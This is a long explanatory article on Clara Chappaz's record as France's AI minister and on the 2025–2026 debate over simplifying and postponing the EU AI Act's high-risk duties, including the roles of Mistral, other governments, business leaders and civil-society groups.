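# Clara Chappaz and France's part in simplifying and delaying the EU AI Act

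## The AI Act's timetable and Chappaz's office

Clara Chappaz was France's minister for artificial intelligence and digital affairs from 21 September 2024 to 5 October 2025. During that time, governments, companies and campaigners were arguing over the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act had entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later, in stages, and by mid-2025 some governments and companies wanted lighter duties or later dates. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, about six weeks after Chappaz left office. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, adopted an amended version in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The clearest French calls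 for a delay came on 18 November 2025 from President Emmanuel Macron and from Anne Le Hénanff, who by then held Chappaz's old portfolio. Chappaz's share of the credit for the outcome therefore depends on what she said earlier and what powers she had as minister.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

Most regulators that have taken up AI have stopped at ethics guidelines and recommendations, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU chose binding rules, and a company's obligations depend mainly on what its system is used for. The Act sets four levels of risk. It bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring or scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next level down, only after meeting a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems,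 such as chatbots, are subject to transparency rules so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds very little for everything else, such as spam filters.

The Act has separate rules, outside these risk tiers, for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. Their providers must, among other things, prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These rules affect Mistral, a Paris company that builds such models, more directly than any other part of the law.

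An AI system can be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams. It is also high-risk if it works as a safety component in a product covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, for example in robot-assisted surgery.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. *Recital 57* of the Act explains that such tools may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination against women, certain age groups, disabled people or people of certain ethnic origins. Before the first sale of software that ranks job applicants, the provider, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must assess how the ranking could go wrong and for whom, and keep that assessment up to date. It must also examine its training data. If the software learned from a firm's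 past hires and most of them were men, the provider must look for the resulting bias and correct it. The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, tell employers how accurate the tool is and where it fails, design it so that a recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking, and make it robust against errors and attacks.

The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check of the system against these requirements. For a hiring tool, the provider does this check itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside body. After the sale, the provider has to keep monitoring how the tool performs. The employer or agency that uses the software has lighter duties, but neglecting them can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What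 the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*.

Legislators gave companies between six months and three years to prepare. The original dates, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets them out, were these:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; duty to ensure that staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
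| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III; transparency duties; general start of enforcement |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in products under Annex I |

The second row has a small exception that matters for a company like Mistral. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original wording, which leaves Article 101 out of the August 2025 batch. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, so for their first year those providers had duties under the Act but faced no Commission fines for breaching them.

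### Why the dates came under strain in 2025

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, a provider has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not give a number. Harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write, are supposed to turn such phrases into something an engineer can test, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Without them, the company with the ranking software has to decide for itself how much testing is enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

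In June 2025 the standards bodies had still not published these standards, lawyers at the firm Covington noted on their blog, Inside Global Tech (2025). The Act also set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice, a voluntary document that shows providers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties. After interested parties objected to the drafts, the Commission published the final text on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the duties began to apply. Some member states, meanwhile, had yet to name the authorities that would supervise the law, although the deadline was 2 August 2025.

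EU legislators later cited delays in the standards and national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk dates. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed them, state that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected and risked a significant rise in costs. The recitals put no figure on the extra cost and should be read as the case for a decision already taken. But the missing standards and the late code were evident well before the amendment was drafted.

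Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, reportedly proposed moving the dates. Inside Global Tech explained that the EU could do this by passing a short law that changes only the dates of application, which people in Brussels call "stopping the clock". The EU had already delayed its deforestation regulation this way in 2024, by a year, and two corporate sustainability directives in 2025. The 2025 delay took less than seven weeks from proposal to publication. To delay the rules for providers of general-purpose models in time, Parliament would have had to act in the week of 7 July, at its last session before the summer break.

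The August 2025 duties took effect on schedule, as *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) reported on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. After that, a postponement could mainly help makers and users of high-risk systems and companies with transparency duties. It was too late for one to give Mistral and its competitors more time to meet their duties as model providers.

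### Leniency, simplification and postponement

Those who wanted relief from the Act in 2025 were asking for different things, and the differences are easy to lose.

Lenient application changes neither the text nor the dates, so it requires no new law. The authorities interpret the duties generously, publish helpful guidance, or refrain from fining a company that is visibly trying to comply. The maker of the ranking software would still have to meet all its duties from 2 August 2026, but could expect some leniency. National authorities largely hold this discretion for most high-risk systems, so France could have offered some leniency at home. The Commission holds it for general-purpose models.

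Simplification changes the Act's duties, or how they apply, to cut the cost of compliance. For example, a small company might get a shorter form for its technical documentation. Critics call some of this deregulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, disagreed at a press conference in June 2025. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025) quotes Virkkunen as saying that simplification "doesn't mean we are downgrading the objectives" and that its main targets were red tape and reporting. Guidance can achieve a little of this simplification, but removing a duty requires amending the Act.

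Postponement, or "stopping the clock", keeps every duty and changes only when it takes effect. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the version under discussion in mid-2025 would move the dates only if compliance aids such as the code of practice were not ready in time.

A minister can ask for both a delay and simpler rules, and the 2026 amendment postponed some duties and simplified others. But asking for simpler rules, or for regulators to be pragmatic, is not the same as asking for a delay. Statements by Chappaz and her colleagues therefore have to be sorted by the type of request.

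### Chappaz's offices

Before entering politics, Chappaz worked for the online fashion companies Zalora and Vestiaire Collective. She then directed the French Tech mission, the government team that promotes French start-ups, from November 2021 to September 2024. The dates come from her declaration to the HATVP, which checks French office-holders for conflicts of interest.

Chappaz joined Michel Barnier's government on 21 September 2024 as secretary of state for AI and digital affairs. She held the lowest ministerial rank and served under the minister for higher education and research. The decree naming the ministers listed her last (French government, 2024). Philippe Latombe, a centrist deputy, noted this in *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*, a written question to her that the National Assembly published on 8 October. He complained that the attachment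 to higher education drastically narrowed her reach, and asked how she would handle the application of European digital laws, including the AI Act.

The reply to Latombe came five months later, on 11 March 2025. By then Parliament had brought down Barnier, and the next prime minister, François Bayrou, had promoted Chappaz to minister delegate under the economy minister, Éric Lombard, on 23 December 2024. According to the reply, she was responsible for carrying out policies in favour of an "ethical, sovereign and competitive" AI, consistent with European rules and in particular the AI Act. She was also responsible for ensuring that three other EU laws, on digital markets, online services and cybersecurity, were properly applied. The AI Act's absence from those three may be an accident of drafting, but it fits a portfolio in which AI was chiefly a matter of industrial policy.

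A minister delegate handles one field under the authority of a senior minister, relies on that minister's departments and signs by delegation. The president sets the limits of the job by decree, on a report from the prime minister and the senior minister. The French government's *Décret no 2025-1125 du 21 novembre 2025* (2025) shows this procedure for a later minister delegate, David Amiel. Chappaz signed official acts, including the French government's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national* (2025), which made appointments to a national advisory committee and carries her name below Bayrou's and Lombard's. On the AI Act, she could argue for a position inside the government, defend it in public and before other European ministers, and help prepare the law's application in France. She could not commit France to a position that Lombard, Bayrou or Macron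 opposed.

No French minister, senior or junior, could change a date in the Act. Under the EU treaties, Parliament and the Council can amend a law of this kind only on a proposal from the Commission. Governments can press the Commission to make a proposal, and they can change it and vote on it once it exists. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the Commission submitted the text of the 2026 amendment, Parliament adopted changes to it in March 2026, and Parliament approved the version agreed with the Council in June. Chappaz left office before the Commission submitted its text, so as a minister she could only use persuasion to seek a delay.

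She also had full powers for only about eleven months, less than her dates in office suggest. After Bayrou lost a confidence vote on 8 September 2025, his ministers stayed on until 5 October as caretakers, limited to current business. Chappaz had also been a caretaker for a similar period in December 2024. The next prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, first gave AI and digital affairs to Naïma Moutchou, a full minister who was also in charge of the civil service. His government resigned the following day, and Moutchou held the post for one week. On 12 October the French government (2025) named Anne Le Hénanff minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, once more under the economy minister.

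Chappaz soon returned to public service when a decree of 10 December 2025 made her France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, according to the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-388 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025). In the same opinion, the authority allowed her to found a consulting firm, on conditions. As a consultant she could not work for companies over which she had exercised certain powers as a minister or, until October 2028, lobby the departments she had used at the economy ministry. As ambassador she worked from the foreign ministry and spoke for France in the G7, the G20, the UN and the OECD (according to an event biography, Paris Blockchain Week's *Clara Chappaz*), none of which can amend EU law.

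Charlie Perreau's *Clara Chappaz* (2026), an article in the newspaper Les Echos, reported on 24 July 2026 that Chappaz was becoming an adviser to Macron. The amendment to the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal the same day. Adrien Abecassis succeeded her as ambassador on 24 August, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026). Her brief at the Élysée covers France's attractiveness to investors, digital affairs and AI. FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026) adds that it includes digital sovereignty, the promotion of French technology companies and the protection of minors online. She has no signing authority as an adviser, but she now works directly for the president who called for the delay. Macron's term ends in May 2027, some months before the first of the postponed high-risk duties applies.

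## What Chappaz said about the AI Act and did for Mistral

Between November 2024 and June 2025, Chappaz defended the AI Act in speeches, in print and before parliament. Her reservations were mostly about how authorities would apply it, and she put them more mildly than Macron did.

### From ai-Pulse to Toulon

In November 2024, less than two months after taking office, Chappaz spoke at ai-Pulse, an AI conference in Paris. French Tech Journal's *ai-Pulse 2024* (2024) reports that she supported the Act but wanted EU countries to implement it practically and uniformly. "The last thing we need", she said, was "each country within Europe having their own position" and companies having to adapt to all of them. Her request concerned how the Act was applied and would not have changed its duties or dates. It was not quite a request for leniency either, because uniform application would leave France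 less room to go easy on its own companies.

Macron went further in February 2025, when he and the EU's digital chief promised to simplify red tape at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting France hosted in Paris, according to Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth*. Chappaz reported on the summit to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 18 March. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Clara Chappaz* (2025), she called the Act "a tool of competitiveness", arguing that it can guarantee fair competition and that it regulates the uses of AI rather than the technology. She added that it must not slow innovation in practice, and promised to ensure that France applied it in a balanced and innovation-friendly way.

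That promise is the closest Chappaz came to asking for leniency. She mentioned the EU's wish to simplify, apparently with approval, but didn't name any duty she wanted to remove or any date she wanted to change. She also didn't explain what innovation-friendly application would involve. A regulator might publish clear guidance, or it might decline to fine a company that breaks the rules. The difference would matter a great deal to a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. The promise also fits awkwardly with her speech at ai-Pulse. If France applied the Act in its own way, other countries could do the same, and companies would face the patchwork she had warned about.

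Chappaz was firmer about foreign companies. When a deputy brought up the speech that the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, gave around the summit, she replied that a company wanting to grow in Europe "must follow European rules". She had just been defending the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so the remark covered European digital law in general. It still suggests that she was not a critic of EU regulation as such.

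Chappaz also told the deputies about Inesia, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, which the government had created just before the summit. It pools the work of existing bodies, such as the computer science institute Inria, rather than adding a new one. She said these bodies could assess how safe and transparent AI models were and whether they complied with the Act. France would need that expertise to enforce the Act whenever its rules took effect.

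Chappaz's warmest defence of the Act appeared in May 2025, in a special issue on AI from Horizons, the centre-right party of the former prime minister Édouard Philippe. Philippe's editorial in Horizons' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) blames excessive regulation for Europe's lag behind the United States and China. In the same issue, Chappaz calls the Act "a civilisational choice" and denies that it is a bureaucratic exercise. She argues that an AI system must not only work but also be just, and she asks for no changes to the Act. Her essay discusses Kant and *Terminator* more than compliance, so it is evidence of her general attitude and not of her views on the timetable.

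On 2 June she and the culture minister, Rachida Dati, opened talks between AI developers and the cultural sector. In her speech, *Lancement concertation IA et culture* (Chappaz, 2025), she called the Act "pioneering, ambitious, demanding" and said that it protected fundamental rights. She told the developers, "I know the international competition, the regulatory barriers, the technical challenges." She did not say which barriers she meant. Her next sentences were about lawful access to data, including books, music and other cultural works, so she is at least as likely to have meant copyright as the AI Act.

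The talks did touch on one of Mistral's duties under the Act, the public summary of training data. In March Chappaz had told deputies that the Commission's template for it would help authors exercise their rights. In the June speech she said that a fair arrangement must respect both creators' rights and companies' trade secrets. A more detailed summary is more useful to a novelist who wants to know whether a model learned from her books, but it also reveals more to Mistral's competitors. Chappaz wanted the two sides to negotiate. She was again addressing how to carry out the Act, and did not ask to drop or delay the duty.

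Four days later, EU telecoms ministers met in Luxembourg, where Poland's digital secretary, Dariusz Standerski, promoted "stopping the clock" on parts of the Act, as Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts* reports. No call by Chappaz for a pause has been found, at that meeting or elsewhere, though a Senate hearing or press interview could still contain one. When Le Hénanff backed a one-year delay in Berlin that November, CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* described it as a shift, which is some indirect evidence that Chappaz had never called for a pause.

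Mistral signed an open letter in July 2025, while Chappaz was in office, asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). Chappaz promoted the company but did not necessarily share its position on the law.

On 29 August the French and German governments agreed on an economic agenda in Toulon. They promised a joint proposal to simplify EU rules on AI, cybersecurity and data, which went beyond anything Chappaz herself had said about the Act. As she was the minister for the field, her office probably worked on the passage, but her personal part in it is unknown. She had little time to follow it up, because Bayrou's government fell ten days later.

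### Mistral as a national champion

Chappaz told the deputies in March that Europe could not just consume or regulate AI but had to build it too. She called Mistral and Hugging Face, a French-founded company that hosts AI models for other developers, world-renowned champions. Her policy was to give such companies what they needed to grow, above all computing power, skilled staff and customers.

Much of this began before she took office. She said France had put €2.5 billion into two successive AI plans since 2018. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, had been among Mistral's investors since the company's first funding round in 2023. In his foreword to the government's AI plan, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), Bayrou wrote that the sudden arrival of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reopened the race and that France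 and Europe could not let others leave them behind.

The largest figure was the €109 billion of private money for data centres that Macron announced at the February summit. It included €50 billion from a partnership with the United Arab Emirates, as well as projects by the Canadian investor Brookfield and the British company Fluidstack. Chappaz said the projects would provide three to four gigawatts of capacity, and that the government had 35 sites ready for data centres. She said that, relative to the size of each country, the plan was on the same scale as Stargate, the $500 billion American project led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The comparison is fair, since the United States has about five times as many people as France, and GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez faire* converts the French sum to $113 billion, a little more than a fifth of Stargate. But both figures were announcements,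 and a data centre in France does not have to serve French companies.

The government planned to train 100,000 people for AI jobs by 2030, with €360 million for nine centres of excellence. It also tried to increase demand by getting more people and organisations to use AI. Chappaz promised civil servants an AI tool of their own and promoted "cafés IA", public discussions meant to reach two million people. The plan "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), from July 2025, encouraged ordinary companies to adopt AI. These programmes enlarge the market without reserving any of it for Mistral, so a small manufacturer that follows the government's advice may well subscribe to ChatGPT instead.

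Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, thought that capital and public purchasing mattered more. He was France's digital minister until May 2022 and co-founded the company in April 2023. On 13 May 2026 he gave evidence under oath to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence, chaired by Philippe Latombe. In the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), he says that a good European start-up can raise €10 million to €30 million fairly easily, but that capital is scarce once it needs to expand. He wanted more European savings to go into technology companies and part of public purchasing to go to European suppliers. He was speaking about the whole sector and said he was not speaking for Mistral. If he is right, data centres and adoption campaigns dealt with only part of the problem.

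Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from the radical-left party La France insoumise, attacked the policy on different grounds at the March hearing. He said a list of private investments with little room for the state was not a strategy. He pointed out that the Emirati fund behind the €50 billion campus was also a partner in Stargate, and that Mistral was allied with Microsoft. He warned that France could end up hosting the machines while foreigners controlled them and the data on them.

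Chappaz answered that France needed the computing capacity and should look beyond who the investors were. She said France had the Jean-Zay supercomputer for public research and was building another, Alice-Recoque, at a cost of €300 million. She defended Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, saying that Mistral needed distributors of that size to reach customers and that it was good news that a French company could strike such a deal.

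This is sound commercial advice, because a large company that already runs its software on Microsoft's cloud can add a Mistral model there without finding a new supplier. But Le Gall was asking about control, and a distributor that also sells competing AI has power over a small partner. Chappaz conceded part of the point when she asked why Europe had no cloud companies of that size. Her remedy was to protect the most sensitive data. France already had a security label for cloud services, SecNumCloud, and she was pressing the Commission for a European certificate, but neither would make Mistral less dependent on Microsoft for sales.

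### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

Le Gall's other complaint was about the AI Act itself and dated back to the final months of its negotiation. GZERO Media dates France's turn towards a more business-friendly policy to late 2023. That June, the European Parliament had voted to impose duties on makers of foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that these companies follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

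They got part of what they wanted. The agreement of December 2023 made duties binding on providers of general-purpose models, with some relief for open-source ones. The heaviest duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, applied only to providers of the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Parliament's version would have required every provider of a foundation model to deal with risks.

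O advised Mistral on public affairs throughout this dispute and until February 2024. He told the inquiry that Mistral had expressed its scepticism at the time. He objected that the Act regulated a model's power regardless of how people used it. Borrowing a comparison from the engineer Luc Julia, he said that no law regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting someone with one. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

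He was not always precise. He said that a company needs authorisation to train a model above the threshold, but the Act requires it to notify the Commission. He also said that the contested rules entered the text in September 2023, but Parliament had voted for its version of them three months earlier. He was more accurate about what the threshold leaves out. It depends on the computation used to train a general-purpose model, not on what customers later do with it. A model used only for harmless tasks would face the same presumption as one used to screen job applicants.

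When Chatelain suggested that his views had changed when he moved from government to Mistral, he said that they had not shifted "one iota". One of his answers to the inquiry supports this. He said he regretted that EU legislators were about to postpone the high-risk rules, and that some of those rules should be stricter, particularly where children are concerned. His new company makes educational AI products and sells them to parents, and he acknowledged that such regulation did not help his business. He seems to believe in strict rules for dangerous uses and few rules for models. That belief was also convenient for someone at Mistral in 2023, because the company made models.

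### Le Gall's charge and Chappaz's reply

Le Gall told Chappaz that 2023 and 2024 had been a turning point for European regulation. He said legislators had weakened its requirements, partly under pressure from the American technology giants and partly to meet Mistral's demands, using innovation as a pretext. He asked why France had pushed to lower some European standards, notably on disinformation. Chappaz answered the disinformation point by citing the Digital Services Act, which the EU agreed on while France chaired the Council. On the AI Act, she said only that France had always wanted to regulate AI through its uses, and that the text did this.

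In her reply, Chappaz explained why France could object to rules on foundation models without opposing regulation altogether. She did not say whether Mistral had asked the government to object, or whether the government had listened. A government can hold a position on principle that a company has also lobbied for, and here it was hard to tell principle from lobbying. A law that regulates only uses puts most of the burden on those who build or use hiring software and credit scoring, and very little on the company that supplies the underlying model.

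The second half of the reply is only partly true. The high-risk rules do depend on how a system is used, but the rules for general-purpose models, which affect Mistral most, apply to the models themselves. O complained to the inquiry about this. Chappaz had been more careful earlier in the hearing, when she said that regulating uses was the Act's "initial philosophy" and matched what France had argued for in the negotiations.

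Le Gall did not prove his case either. Mistral had a former digital minister as its adviser during the talks, it made its objections known, and France took a very similar line. This shows that Mistral had access to the government and that the two agreed, but not that France acted because Mistral asked. The government had its own reasons to want a French competitor to the American companies. Chappaz may not have known whether Mistral influenced France's position, since in 2023 she was at the French Tech mission and not yet in government.

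An allegation about the same negotiations casts doubt on Chappaz's claim that France had "always" wanted to regulate uses of AI. In a debate recorded by the Assemblée nationale, another deputy from Le Gall's party, which opposes the government, cited the investigative outlet Disclose on France's conduct. An unnamed source quoted by Disclose alleged that France was the only country to ask for policing to be left out of the Act entirely. If this is correct, France wanted to exempt one of the most sensitive uses of AI, which the principle Chappaz cited does not explain.

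## The arguments for and against a delay

Chappaz is not known to have asked for later dates, but from June 2025 several of her counterparts in other governments did. Their main reason was that the harmonised standards for high-risk systems did not exist yet. A company that designed its own tests to meet the August 2026 deadline might have to redo them once the standards came out. Stieffatre reports in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* that Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked in an October interview, if companies "can't comply, what's the point?"

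### How far each government went

Poland's paper for the telecoms Council of 6 June, published as the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), was more tentative than the debate that followed. It lists stopping the clock in a long table of stakeholders' ideas, "offered for further analysis". This meant postponing a law's dates if compliance tools such as standards were not available, and it also covered the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products.

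Dariusz Standerski, the Polish deputy minister who promoted the idea at the Council, explained his terms a few days later to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He wanted to delay the duties, including those for general-purpose models, only if the tools were late. He admitted that no amendment could pass before the general-purpose duties began in August, so he suggested an informal deal in which the Commission would not sue governments that failed to implement them. CADE Project's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems* describes a milder plan that Poland also circulated, which would have suspended penalties for high-risk systems for six to twelve months while authorities kept their oversight powers.

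Czechia's deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, went further and asked for a two-year delay. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reports that he meant every part of the Act not yet in place, while heise's *AI Regulation* reports that he meant only some of those parts. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late. Stage Olsen called for a moratorium on new digital rules in general. Spain's Óscar López supported simplification but not deregulation, and said the task was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping them.

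Most of the other ministers said nothing about a pause. Their governments had not had time to agree on a position, according to *EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital rules* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The June meeting therefore showed that a delay had some determined supporters, but not that a majority wanted one. In October, Stieffatre's non-exhaustive list of countries supporting a pause included Denmark, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal, but not France.

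Sweden's Ulf Kristersson was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). On 25 June his office confirmed that he would raise it with other EU leaders in Brussels that week. He had told the Swedish parliament that the Act was confusing because it would take effect "without there being common standards", a remark quoted in Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*

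Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a partial pause in a speech on 16 September (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He said that the Act's first bans had caused no major complications and that the code of practice had clarified what model developers had to do, but he wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks".

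Draghi did not mention standards or give an end date, so his pause would have been harder to end than Poland's. It would also be difficult to learn the rules' drawbacks while nobody had to follow them. Draghi added that enforcement should be based on risks demonstrated and assessed after the fact. That would change the Act's design as well as its timetable, because the Act requires the maker of a hiring tool to check it before the first sale.

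### The chief executives' letter

On 3 July nearly 50 business leaders published an open letter to the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business campaign led by the American investment firm General Catalyst, now lists 58 signatories. They include the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy also signed, though some press reports instead named Siemens, a separate company. Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, refused to sign because he thought the letter did not go far enough, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*.

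The signatories asked for a two-year delay to both the general-purpose duties due in August 2025 and the high-risk duties due in August 2026, partly to give companies time to prepare and partly to let legislators simplify the rules further. In Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025), the lawyer Nils Rauer notes that they did not question the need for regulation and were concerned with legal certainty. That is fair, but using the delay to simplify the rules makes them less certain. A company that expects legislators to rewrite the rules during the pause has little reason to spend money on meeting the current ones.

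Mistral's most pressing duties were those for general-purpose models. The Commission had still not published the code of practice when Mensch signed, but did so a week later. On 1 August Kroet (2025) reported that Mistral was among the first 26 companies to sign the code, along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta had refused. Mistral is still on the European Commission's list of signatories.

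Mistral signed the code about three weeks after seeing the final text, which makes it harder to believe that it needed a two-year delay. This evidence is limited, because signing is only a promise to comply and Mistral faced no Commission fines for another year. Asking for a delay is also consistent with taking the most convenient route to compliance once the request had failed.

### The case against

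The Commission turned the chief executives down the next day. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there was "no grace period" and "no pause". He said that Parliament and the Council had written the dates into law and that the Commission had to enforce it, but he did not argue that the dates were right. He also mentioned the simplification package due later in the year. A journalist pointed out that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, had just said in an interview that a decision on stopping the clock would come the following month, and Regnier did not contradict her.

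On 22 September, Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told the European Parliament's civil liberties committee that an "overall moratorium" was not being considered, according to Kroet's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. Volman's refusal was narrower than Regnier's because it did not rule out postponing only the high-risk duties, which the Commission proposed eight weeks later.

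At the June Council, Virkkunen said that talk of a delay had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the Act. She also said that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of it if the standards were late, which kept the talk going. Her warning is a good argument for deciding quickly, whether for or against a delay, because either decision would have ended the uncertainty.

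Civil-society groups rejected any delay. Forty-three organisations and nine individuals signed the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), dated 9 July, from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The signatories, who include EDRi, the consumer federation BEUC and Amnesty International, argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. They wanted an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change.

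They also feared that legislators would change more than the dates. They thought the EU's first simplification package, on corporate sustainability, had gone far beyond its stated aims and weakened the laws it amended. The European Ombudsman was investigating how the Commission had prepared it. A bill that changes only dates would partly answer this objection, but the chief executives were asking for time so that the rules could change.

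Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who later helped lead its negotiations on the amendment, took a middle position. He told a conference that companies needed to know what they had to comply with and that a delay was acceptable. According to Duball (2025) in *Navigate 2025*, he warned that a long delay would deprive the Act of "the momentum it needs to work", but he did not say how long would be too long.

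Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. He still wanted regulators to apply the law as well as they could, because he thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to give way at the first opposition.

### Could companies comply without standards?

Stage Olsen's "can't comply" is too strong for most high-risk systems, because the Act does not require providers to use harmonised standards. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, can devise its own tests, though it would probably pay more for lawyers and engineers and would not have the legal presumption of compliance. The European Union's legislators had every reason to state the case for delay strongly in the amendment's recitals, but they cited burdens and costs and did not call compliance impossible.

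The argument that compliance would have been impossible is stronger for some biometric systems. Where no standards exist, the Act requires providers of these systems to use an outside assessor designated under the Act. According to the recitals, national arrangements for these assessments were also late. If no designated assessor had been available, the provider could not lawfully have sold the system, however much it spent.

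The duties for general-purpose models took effect only three weeks after the code appeared, and Draghi's remarks in September suggest that developers coped. This is only a partial test of whether companies need more time, because those duties fell on a fairly small group of companies that faced no immediate threat of fines. The high-risk rules also reach small software firms and their customers.

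Regulators could have eased the problem without changing the dates. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer, told Andrews that the authorities gave companies time to adjust after EU judges struck down two arrangements for sending personal data abroad. Such leniency reduces the fear of fines, but engineers would still not know how much testing is enough.

The best evidence would be a comparison between the costs of companies that prepared without standards and those of similar companies that prepare once the standards are available. Neither the chief executives nor EDRi offered such figures. From what is known, the lack of standards was a good reason to give many companies more time, but it did not show that all of them needed two years.

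### Does a delay reward those who did not prepare?

A company that spent money in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 gains little from a delay, while a competitor that waited gets longer to catch up. Likewise, a delay does little for governments that named their supervisory authorities on time and gives the others longer to do so. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a campaign group that signed the EDRi letter, warned of a "vicious circle" after a meeting with regulators and governments in September. According to Stieffatre, it said the prospect of a pause could lead governments to put off naming their authorities.

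EDRi and its co-signatories said that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards and was now using them as a reason for delay. They cited research on industry's influence over the drafting, but gave no source for the claim that industry had made the standards late. Stage Olsen, who wanted the pause, blamed the public authorities instead, saying "It's our fault if we're not ready."

Czechia was ahead of Germany in putting the Act into national law, according to heise, but still asked for the longer delay, so the countries that wanted more time were not only those that had fallen behind. After the Commission made its proposal, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise advised its members in *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025) that those who kept mapping their AI systems and improving their internal controls during a pause would be best prepared later. The advice is sensible,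 but it does not show how many companies followed it.

If the duties begin only when the standards are ready, the company experts who help write the standards can influence when their employers have to comply, a risk Standerski acknowledged. A fixed date, which legislators chose in 2026, removes the incentive to slow the standards, but they could still be unfinished when it arrives. Comparing the standards committees' pace before and after the postponement, and checking when governments named their authorities, would show whether the extra time slowed the work.

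### Systems already on the market

Supporters presented the delay as only a change of date, but it also leaves some systems outside the high-risk rules, which do not cover products put on the market before the rules apply.

Suppose a company first sells a CV-ranking tool to private employers on 1 November 2027, and a competitor launches an almost identical one on 1 January 2028. Under the delay, the Act's high-risk requirements apply to such tools from 2 December 2027, so the January tool must meet all of them before its first sale, while the November tool is exempt. Employers who use the November tool are also exempt from the Act's high-risk duties, and its maker can still sell new copies of the same model in 2029 without meeting the requirements. The exemption ends only if the maker significantly changes the design, and then the tool must comply in full.

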